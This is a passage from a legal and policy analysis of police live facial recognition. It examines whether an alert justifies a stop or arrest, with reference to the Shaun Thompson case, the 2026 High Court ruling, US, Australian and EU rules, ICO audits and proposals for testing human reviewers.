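Fingerprints would resolve most doubts about a match, but officers cannot take them from an unwilling person just because they would be useful. Holgate and Farbey agree with an earlier court that taking fingerprints is "intrusive", like taking DNA or entering a home, so police need a specific statutory power to do it. The police need no such power to use LFR, because their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime allows them to photograph and compare faces.

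Section 61(6A) of PACE allows an officer to take fingerprints without consent, away from a police station, if she reasonably suspects the person of an offence and either cannot readily find out his name or has reasonable grounds to doubt the name he gives. She needs the same level of suspicion as for an arrest, but does not have to show that an arrest is necessary. Someone listed as missing, or listed because of a court order he seems to be obeying, is not suspected of an offence, so the power does not apply.

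Officers can check a person's fingerprints to test an alert, but without the person's consent they must already have reasonable suspicion, based on the alert and whatever else they know. A weak alert, which most needs checking, is therefore not enough on its own to let them check fingerprints without consent.

A facial search on a phone has a lower threshold. According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer may run one if she has "a reason to speak with someone" who can't or won't give a name. In one of its examples, officers use a search to identify a drunk man who cannot speak and has no identification, then take him home. After an LFR alert, however, a phone search is the easiest check for officers to make but the least likely to expose a false match, because it mostly repeats the comparison that produced the alert. If one program matches a man to his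 brother's photo, another may well do the same.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Officers did not need any legal grounds to approach Thompson at London Bridge and ask who he was, but they did need a legal power to hold him. Holgate and Farbey record that officers "stopped, detained and questioned" him, which went beyond a conversation he could walk away from. Big Brother Watch says that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, and that officers repeatedly demanded fingerprint scans and inspected him for scars and tattoos. The published accounts do not identify the power officers were using. They do not mention a search for weapons, so the most likely candidates are the power of arrest, which officers threatened but did not use, and the power to take fingerprints.

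Stopping and arresting someone both depend on reasonable suspicion of an offence. Thompson had done nothing, so any suspicion had to come from his brother's watchlist entry. The court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation of grievous bodily harm. Breaking a condition of bail is not usually an offence in itself, but officers could suspect the brother of grievous bodily harm.

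The match was weaker than the listing. According to the judgment, 2.1 per cent of the Met's alerts between 1 January and 10 September 2024 were false, so the odds that a typical alert was right were about 47 to 1. Thompson's documents then gave officers evidence that this alert was wrong. If 90 per cent of innocent people could produce documents as good as his, but only 1 per cent of wanted men could, the odds would fall to about 1 to 2, or a one in three chance that he was the man on the list. That chance is still higher than in *Cumming*, so a court might well have found that officers had reasonable suspicion even after seeing the documents.

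The figures make the officers' case look stronger than it is, because a man with a brother on the list is much more likely than average to cause a false alert. The officers also doubted the match. Lord Devlin's definition implies that an officer can suspect someone while having doubts, but *O'Hara* requires the officer to actually suspect the person, not merely want to make certain. A check of the Police National Computer ended the stop. The officers could presumably have made that check at the start, and a court could ask why they did not.

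Ball reports that Thompson told the BBC that when he asked what he was wanted for, officers replied, "that's what we're here to find out". This remark might have mattered more than anything above, because if the officer who held him did not know what the listed man had supposedly done, she could not have suspected Thompson of doing it. But this is Thompson's recollection, and the officer may have known and chosen not to say.

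His refusal to give fingerprints added very little to the grounds for arrest. If officers still had reasonable suspicion, they could have taken the prints without his agreement. If they did not, they could not lawfully have arrested him either, because refusing a voluntary request is not an offence. The threat of arrest was lawful only if they still had reasonable suspicion when they made it.

No court decided the point. Thompson originally also challenged the policy in force at the time of the stop, but in December 2024 the parties agreed that he would withdraw that part of his claim in return for legal costs and a payment.

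### What the High Court decided in April 2026

The remaining claim concerned the September 2024 policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo argued that it gave officers so much freedom over where to put the cameras that it lacked the "quality of law" the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The judges had to decide whether the policy gave officers discretion so broad that its scope depended on their own will. They found that it did not and dismissed the claim. The rules on why the Met may use LFR, whom it may look for and where it may put the cameras limit one another, and an authorising officer must also find each deployment proportionate.

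The claimants accepted that the Met has the power to use LFR and did not ask the court to decide whether its use was justified or proportionate. The judges held that complaints about how officers apply the policy fell outside the claim. The judgment quotes the policy's warning about arrests on an alert alone only to describe the policy. The court was not asked whether an alert gives reasonable suspicion, or whether the stop of Thompson was lawful. The ruling therefore does not show that police may stop someone because of an alert.

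The earlier case against South Wales Police did not settle the question either, because no officer had stopped the claimant, Ed Bridges, when he walked past the cameras. In the two leading English cases on LFR, the courts examined the cameras and the watchlists but did not rule on the encounter that follows an alert.

In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights condemned a power that let officers search people on a hunch, without suspicion. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, contrasted that power with the Met's rules for deploying cameras. A future claimant could instead use *Gillan* to argue that a "general expectation" of approaching everyone flagged becomes a power to stop without suspicion if people aren't in practice free to leave. The Met could answer that an engagement may involve only asking a question.

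Thompson said after the judgment that he wanted to appeal, with Big Brother Watch's support. In May 2026, William Page, a legal academic at Birmingham, still said Thompson intended to appeal in a post on the media-law blog Inforrm. There seems to have been no announcement since of whether the Court of Appeal will hear the case. Page mainly regrets that the claim covered so little. He thinks the legality of the policy rests on "an incomplete legal analysis" because the court did not consider whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary.

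### Whether a reliable alert is enough

The argument that an alert is sufficient grounds for a stop or arrest follows from the English authorities. Officers may rely on information they have not checked, courts accept modest probabilities, and a system that is right more than 99 times in 100 is far more reliable than most of the descriptions police act on. Few people would object if an officer arrested a man because a reliable colleague had recognised him as wanted for rape. If the software is more reliable than the colleague, it is hard to see why an alert should count for less.

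In *The long arm of the algorithm*, Kotsoglou and Oswald (2020) examine facial recognition both as evidence and as a trigger for police intervention. They start from the idea that criminal law depends on people's ability to recognise particular individuals and events as instances of abstract terms. "Reasonable suspicion" is such a term, and an officer who applies it must be able to explain why it fits the person in question. An officer who knows only that a score passed 0.64 can report that result but can hardly explain it. Dixon similarly argues in *Suspicion by design*, written for the campaign group StopWatch, that in practice police treat alerts as "a sort of de facto ground" for action, which replaces suspicion of an individual with opaque rules.

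The system's accuracy record has limits as an explanation for suspecting someone, though an officer could argue that she is relying on it as she would on the record of a colleague with a good memory for faces. It is an average over many deployments and can be wrong for a particular one. The Met's success rate would have badly misled an officer at London's railway stations, where the only alert in the first half-year was false. The record also combines all kinds of faces, so it doesn't show whether the man in front of her has a brother who looks like him.

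In practice, the two positions differ only over a narrow group of people. Most people officers approach give a name or show a document, which gives the officer something besides the alert. Someone who runs away or lies about his name gives her further grounds. The hard case is a man who calmly says nothing and keeps walking. If he is on the watchlist for rape, and the officer has compared the faces and thinks they match, English law probably allows her to arrest him if the system has a good record in that kind of place. Under the Met's policy, she should make more enquiries first, although the policy also leaves arrest to her discretion.

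If an officer may not arrest on the strength of an alert when the person stays silent, nearly all the people she lets go will be ones the police wanted. Allowing the arrest means that a few people the police were not looking for will spend hours in custody for exercising their right to silence. The seriousness of the offence ought to affect the choice, and the necessity condition for arrest allows for that better than a fixed rule about alerts would.

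Critics who ask for "independent" grounds sometimes confuse evidence that connects a person to an offence with evidence that the officer has stopped the right person. For any case in which software has supplied a name, Eurasia Review proposes disregarding that suggestion and checking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. This test works well for a retrospective search, where the software may be the only reason anyone suspected the person. In LFR, the evidence of the offence usually exists before the cameras are switched on, so the officer needs independent evidence of identity, such as a name, fingerprint or tattoo that matches the file.

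### How American law treats a match

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have reasonable suspicion for a brief stop and probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest. American courts seem to have decided little about live facial recognition alerts, but the Supreme Court has ruled on several similar situations.

In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), an officer checked a truck's number plate, learned that its owner had lost his licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The court held that he could reasonably assume the owner was driving. It added that the suspicion would have disappeared if, for example, the owner was in his sixties and the officer saw a driver in her twenties. By this reasoning, an alert could support a brief stop, but an officer could not ignore an obvious difference in age, like the one that led reviewers in Soho to reject their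 first match.

In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of the wrong man as a reasonable mistake. Police had good evidence against Hill, but when they went to his flat they found Miller, who fitted Hill's description. They arrested Miller even though he showed them identification. But the officers had more to go on than the resemblance, because Miller was alone in Hill's flat with a pistol in view.

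In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can give police probable cause to search a vehicle. It treated controlled tests as better evidence of a dog's reliability than results on the road, since a dog that reacts to an empty car may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A police department could make the same argument for face recognition software with good test results. The comparison is limited because tests with volunteers rarely include people who closely resemble the wanted person, such as a sibling.

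The Constitution sets a minimum, and some states have added rules about facial recognition. Washington State's 2020 law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, but a detective could still meet that requirement by adding a line-up in which the witness chooses the same look-alike. Maryland's 2024 law, which came too late to help Kimberlee Williams, is stricter because the supporting evidence must have been obtained independently. In 2022, Virginia barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. As a result, a judge may see a line-up identification without learning that software chose the suspect.

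Detroit's rules come from the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom the city's police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match. Under the 2024 agreement, detectives may not hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the lead and a line-up that followed it. They must document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used the software to obtain warrants. The rules close the gap in the Washington rule, but only for one police department and only for cases in which the software suggests a suspect.

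Elsewhere in the country, a detective can still build a case on very little evidence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* describes the case against Christopher Gatlin, whom a transit detective accused of assaulting a security guard. According to the article, the only evidence that led to him was a facial recognition match from a blurry video still of a hooded attacker. It also cites a Wired report that federal directives forbidding enforcement based solely on a match disappeared from public view early in President Trump's second term. The directives may still be in force, but an arrested person would find it harder to show that an officer had broken them.

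### Western Australia's rule

The Western Australian police modelled their 2026 trial mainly on the Met's, according to their proposal, *Overt Live Facial Recognition (OLFR)*. Their rule on alerts is shorter and firmer than the Met's. The force's public page, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, states that an alert "is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers." The Met tells its officers that an alert "should not be taken as" sufficient, and makes an exception for people who do not comply.

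| Place | What police may not do on a match alone | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| London | Arrest, search or detain, with an exception for people who do not comply | Force policy |
| Western Australia | Arrest or use any other power | Force's public statement |
| Washington State | Establish probable cause | State law |
| Maryland | Establish probable cause without independently obtained evidence | State law |
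| Virginia | Use the match to show probable cause in a warrant application | State law |
| Detroit | Hold a line-up, or seek a warrant even with a line-up | Court settlement |

The Australian force counts 201 of its 209 alerts as correct. A court applying the ordinary test might well accept a match of that quality as reasonable suspicion, so the force has probably set itself a stricter standard than the law does. Officers have still made arrests, with Eurasia Review reporting 79 in the first three months. But the force's rule is a statement on a website, which has less legal weight than a statute. Someone arrested on an alert alone could complain that officers had broken the rule, but to win damages he would probably have to show that they had also broken the general law.

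The wider wording matters most when a flagged person won't identify himself. Police in Western Australia can require a name and address from someone they reasonably suspect of an offence, and refusing is an offence. If officers follow the force's statement, they cannot make that demand on the basis of an alert alone, so a person who refuses commits no offence and they cannot arrest him for refusing.

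## Laws that require a human to review a match

Western Australia's rule limits what officers may do with an alert. Other laws require police to wait for a person's judgement before they act on a match. The table shows whose judgement each law requires and which acts have to wait for it.

| Rule | Who must review | Before what | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Any action or decision based on the identification | Police, if EU or national law finds the rule disproportionate |
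| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | In effect, one person | A decision with an adverse legal effect or another significant effect | Decisions that a law authorises, with safeguards |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025 | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | A decision with an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious one | Decisions that the law requires or authorises, or consent |
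| Surveillance Camera Code, England and Wales | A person | A decision that affects someone adversely | None stated |
| Washington State and Colorado | One or more trained people who can change the decision | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Some uses that federal authorities require |

### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes as high-risk any system that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Under Article 14(5), users of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Approaching someone to ask their name presumably counts as acting on it, so both people would have to finish their checks before an officer approached.

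Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the operator, they may work for different organisations, and it can be enough for the system to record their verifications automatically. The log must identify the people who checked each match, so an investigator could find out who had approved a mistaken one. The Act does not specify whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's answer. This matters because people in the experiments leaned towards an earlier answer whether they thought it came from a computer or a person.

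The rule applies to police forces indirectly. The manufacturer must either build the two-person check into the system or tell users how to carry it out, and the force must follow the instructions. The force must also assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and support them. The manufacturer must design the system so that these people can stay alert to automation bias and overrule the result. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

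Police don't have to follow the EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a match where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act sets no test for what counts as disproportionate. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places unless a national law allows it, and only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim or someone suspected of a serious crime. A parliament that authorised the cameras could therefore drop the second reviewer in the same statute. A weaker rule would still bar police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Officers could comply by checking a man's passport, without anyone looking at the two faces again.

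The weaker rule has applied since February 2025. The two-person rule was due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for facial recognition now start on 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line. Police have no experience yet of carrying out the two-person rule in the street.

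### Decisions without a person

An older European law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, restricts police decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not specify how carefully a person must review a match before the decision is no longer solely automated. European data protection authorities have advised that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

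A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may have raised the standard for human review. A German credit agency, Schufa, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had turned her down. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, which does not cover police work of this kind. If a court read the police directive the same way, an alert that reviewers almost always approve could itself count as the decision, even though a person had approved it.

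The UK copied the directive into section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. Section 49 barred police from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules for most kinds of data, which let police automate a significant decision if the person affected can contest it and have someone intervene. Police still may not automate such decisions using sensitive data, which includes the biometric templates used in facial recognition, unless the person consents or the law requires or authorises the decision.

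The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision better, as one taken with no "meaningful human involvement". Under that definition, an operator who approves every alert without looking is not meaningfully involved. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could in principle declare that an operator's approval always counts.

LFR as British forces use it probably passes the new test. Even if the operator's check is not meaningful, an engagement officer still decides whether to approach, and another human decision comes before any arrest. Asking someone a question they are free to ignore is also unlikely to count as a significant decision. The rule would matter more where an alert goes straight to an officer who detains people based on it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, could then reprimand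 the force, fine it or order it to stop.

The Data Protection Act also requires police to log how staff use personal data in automated systems. The ICO recommended in *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that ministers consider how much protection these logs already give before adding more safeguards. A log can show that an operator opened an alert and how soon she answered, but not whether she compared the faces. An answer after half a second would strongly suggest that she didn't.

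### Bridges and the codes

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered whether a human check could make up for the force never having found out whether its software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted. Computer Weekly quotes the Information Commissioner's Office as saying that it intervened on the claimant's side.

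The judges treated the officer's review as an important safeguard but found that it did not satisfy the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. They observed that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying others, as the criminal courts have long known. A force therefore had to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased.

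The court did not rule on how accurate reviewers have to be, but its reasoning also applies to them. If a force needs to know how often its software is wrong about Black women, it also needs to know how often the operators it relies on to correct the software are wrong about them. No English court seems to have extended the reasoning this way.

Under the Surveillance Camera Code, which applies to the police and local councils, facial recognition should always involve human intervention before a decision that affects someone adversely. This covers more decisions than the Data Protection Act does, because a short, embarrassing stop may affect a person adversely without having any legal effect. Police must have regard to the code, and a court may take a breach into account, but a breach does not by itself make anyone liable. The ICO says in its consultation response that codes of practice generally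 work this way, and that regulators have to base action on the legislation behind them.

No British rule on LFR seems to require two people to agree before officers approach someone. The College of Policing's definitions depend on the operator's view of an alert, and the Met's policy leaves the decision to one engagement officer with the operator's help. Forces that involve two people do so by choice. South Wales Police told ITV News that a team in the van and an intervention team on the ground both helped decide whether to stop someone. The Home Office's two comparisons at ports also come from its own procedures, which it could change without Parliament's approval.

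### American review statutes

Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It defines this as review by one or more trained people "who have the authority to alter the decision under review". Colorado adopted almost the same words in 2022. The training must cover what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret and act on its results. A reviewer who is allowed to overrule the software but never does would meet the definition.

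It's unclear whether Washington's human review rule covers a police stop. The state's list of significant decisions includes those that provide or deny lending, housing, jobs, health care and "criminal justice". Denying someone bail fits that wording better than stopping him to ask his name. British-style live deployments would be hard to run in Washington because agencies need a warrant for real-time identification, unless there is an emergency or they are looking for a missing person under a court order.

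Virginia's 2022 law mainly regulates the software. The program must have found at least 98 per cent of true matches in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The law also requires a state policy on the nature and frequency of users' training, but sets no score they must reach. An operator who breaks her agency's policy commits a minor crime and must retrain before using the system again. This personal sanction is tougher than any in the European rules, but it does not apply to an operator who follows the policy and usually misidentifies people.

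### What the Information Commissioner's auditors found

Between 2025 and 2026 the ICO audited police use of facial recognition, beginning with South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gives live facial recognition (LFR) in South Wales the top rating, "high" assurance. Of the individual ratings for LFR, 80 per cent were high, 17 per cent reasonable and 3 per cent limited. The auditors made six recommendations on LFR, one of them high priority. The main areas for improvement were how long the force kept data and how it updated its policies.

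The scope of the audit included whether the design of LFR met "expectations of fairness and accuracy", but none of the summary's findings on live use concerns how often operators judged a match correctly. They cover impact assessments, the lawful origin of watchlist images, notices to the public and similar matters. According to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*, Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, was satisfied that trained staff oversaw the system and that no decision was solely automated. That answers the Data Protection Act's question about automated decisions, but a force could get the same rating even if its operators let half of the false alerts through.

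The later audits were less favourable. Greater Manchester Police and West Yorkshire Police received the second-highest rating, "reasonable", for live use. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that Greater Manchester's retrospective searches were rated only "limited", because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined people's roles. Leicestershire Police were not using LFR at the time of their audit. Essex Police had already paused their use of LFR over possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* quotes Essex as saying that it had sought further academic assessment and revised its procedures, and was now confident enough to start again.

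The ICO made 107 recommendations across the five audits, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* lists training and senior oversight among the matters needing urgent attention, and reports that forces' compliance was generally better in live use than in retrospective searches.

The audit of the Met followed in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the ICO made 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective searches, and rated both areas "reasonable". All three urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches. On live use, the auditors found that the Met did not refresh staff training or officially record how many people had completed it.

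This gap is more serious than the rating suggests. Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley has called review by trained officers crucial, but without an official record of completion, the Met would struggle to prove that a particular reviewer was trained. The gap would matter even more under the AI Act, which allows only trained people to take part in the check. Even a complete record would show only that reviewers attended the training. In the experiments, half-day courses in face comparison made people more confident but no more accurate, so refreshing the training would help only if the Met also measured whether it worked.

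The ICO has urged all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) lists three possible sources of such outcomes: the design of the technology, the data used to train it, and the make-up of the watchlist. It does not list the reviewer, who may find some groups' faces harder to tell apart. The software's errors lead to a stop when the reviewer fails to catch them.

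### The promised UK law

The Home Office consulted on a specific law for police facial recognition and published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), on 4 November. The government plans to legislate through its Police Reform Bill, and in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) it promises "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the watchdog could pause deployments and would be consulted on a new code of practice, and that forces would need evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race.

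The bill had not reached Parliament when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November. He welcomed the plan but asked which duties would be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. The first question matters for human review because, if the rule appears only in a code, an innocent person stopped after a careless check may have no direct way to enforce it. Big Brother Watch also objects that codes "offer little legal accountability if breached".

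The ICO prefers detailed rules in the legislation. If ministers choose codes instead, it wants Parliament to approve them. It also suggests counting human involvement as a safeguard when judging how far a use of facial recognition interferes with people's rights. If this were the only factor, a force could justify more intrusive cameras by promising a review whose quality nobody had measured. The ICO would also consider whether the technology works, and a regulator could also assess how well people check its results.

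### Whether any rule requires an accurate reviewer

None of these rules requires a force to show that its reviewers are usually right. The AI Act comes closest by requiring reviewers to have the "necessary competence", which a court or regulator could read as requiring a test. Washington's law accepts any reviewer who is trained and has authority. The British rules depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved, and an attentive operator who is bad at comparing faces would meet that standard.

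Lawmakers have been much more willing to set standards for software than for the people who review its matches. Virginia requires 98 per cent accuracy, the College of Policing recommends a limit on false alerts per face scanned, and the British government wants independent tests for bias. One reason is that software is easier to test. A laboratory can run a program on millions of pairs of faces in a day, and the result holds for every copy of the program. Operators have to be tested individually, on far fewer pairs, and their performance changes with tiredness and with how often true matches appear.

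A law could manage these difficulties by requiring each operator to pass a test every year on realistic pairs of faces, scored separately for pairs that match and pairs that don't. It could also require forces to plant look-alike pairs in the live queue and publish how many their operators accepted in total. Forces would need totals because one operator might see only a few dozen planted pairs a year, too few to assess that operator reliably.

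The government's consultation proposed merging the Forensic Science Regulator and the commissioner's office into a single body, which would make it easier to check whether LFR operators are competent. The regulator's code already covers whether people who give forensic evidence have demonstrated their competence, and the new body could apply the same test to LFR operators. The ICO says that data protection law is "not well placed to address technical standards in isolation", so its own audits are unlikely to provide this check.

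### Two people in the street

In the earlier calculation, adding a second independent judgement raised the share of correct stops from 43 to 69 per cent. A second review can also take little time. On the busy day in Brixton, with 25 alerts, a second reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would have worked for about four minutes in total. If both reviewers looked at the same time on separate screens, the flagged passer-by would get no further away than with one reviewer.

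If the law required both reviewers to agree, police could not stop someone on a disputed match. In the London trials, the Met's practice was to intervene when reviewers were split, and officers with phones stopped people whose matches the control room had rejected. Requiring the control room and the officers on the street to agree would have prevented the stop of the 14-year-old in Romford. It would also have prevented the stop of a wanted person half an hour earlier, which officers made against the reviewers' advice.

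Article 14(5) would not necessarily have prevented the boy's stop, because it requires two people to confirm a match but does not address rejections. If two of the five officers who surrounded him had each looked at the phone and accepted the match, the force could argue that it had complied, even though the control room disagreed. The more people who see an alert, the more likely it is that two will accept it. If four people see each alert and each independently accepts 30 per cent of false ones, about 35 per cent of false alerts will get at least two acceptances, compared with 30 per cent for a single reviewer. The law should require forces to name the two reviewers in advance, or treat any rejection as final.

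The main argument against the rule is that it makes police miss people they are looking for, and miss more of them as the software improves. In the invented example, each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of correct alerts and 30 per cent of false ones. When 70 per cent of alerts are correct, a second reviewer prevents one wrong stop for each sought person she lets go. Above that share, the sought people she lets go outnumber the wrong stops she prevents. When 990 of 1,000 alerts are correct, she prevents about two wrong stops and lets another 89 sought people go.

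Better reviewers would change these figures, but a force with the Met's published record could still make a serious argument that the rule is disproportionate. The Met could not have made that argument in 2018, when identity checks confirmed eight of 42 matches.

Each of two reviewers may also feel less responsible than a single reviewer would. An operator who knows that a colleague will check after her may let a doubtful match through, and the colleague may take her approval as a reason to agree. British police try to avoid this by making one engagement officer answerable for the decision. A two-person rule could keep that officer answerable, since she could be the second reviewer and would still have to know the grounds for whatever she did next. She would have to judge the images before hearing the operator's view.

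A human check of the faces would do little to help someone wrongly put on the watchlist, or a man whose similar-looking brother is on it.

A parliament could make the European exception depend on evidence. It could require two reviewers at the start of any deployment programme, and allow a single reviewer after planted pairs and identity checks had shown that the software and the reviewer were reliable in that kind of place. A force that moved its cameras from a high street to a railway station, or lowered its threshold, would need two reviewers again until it had new results.
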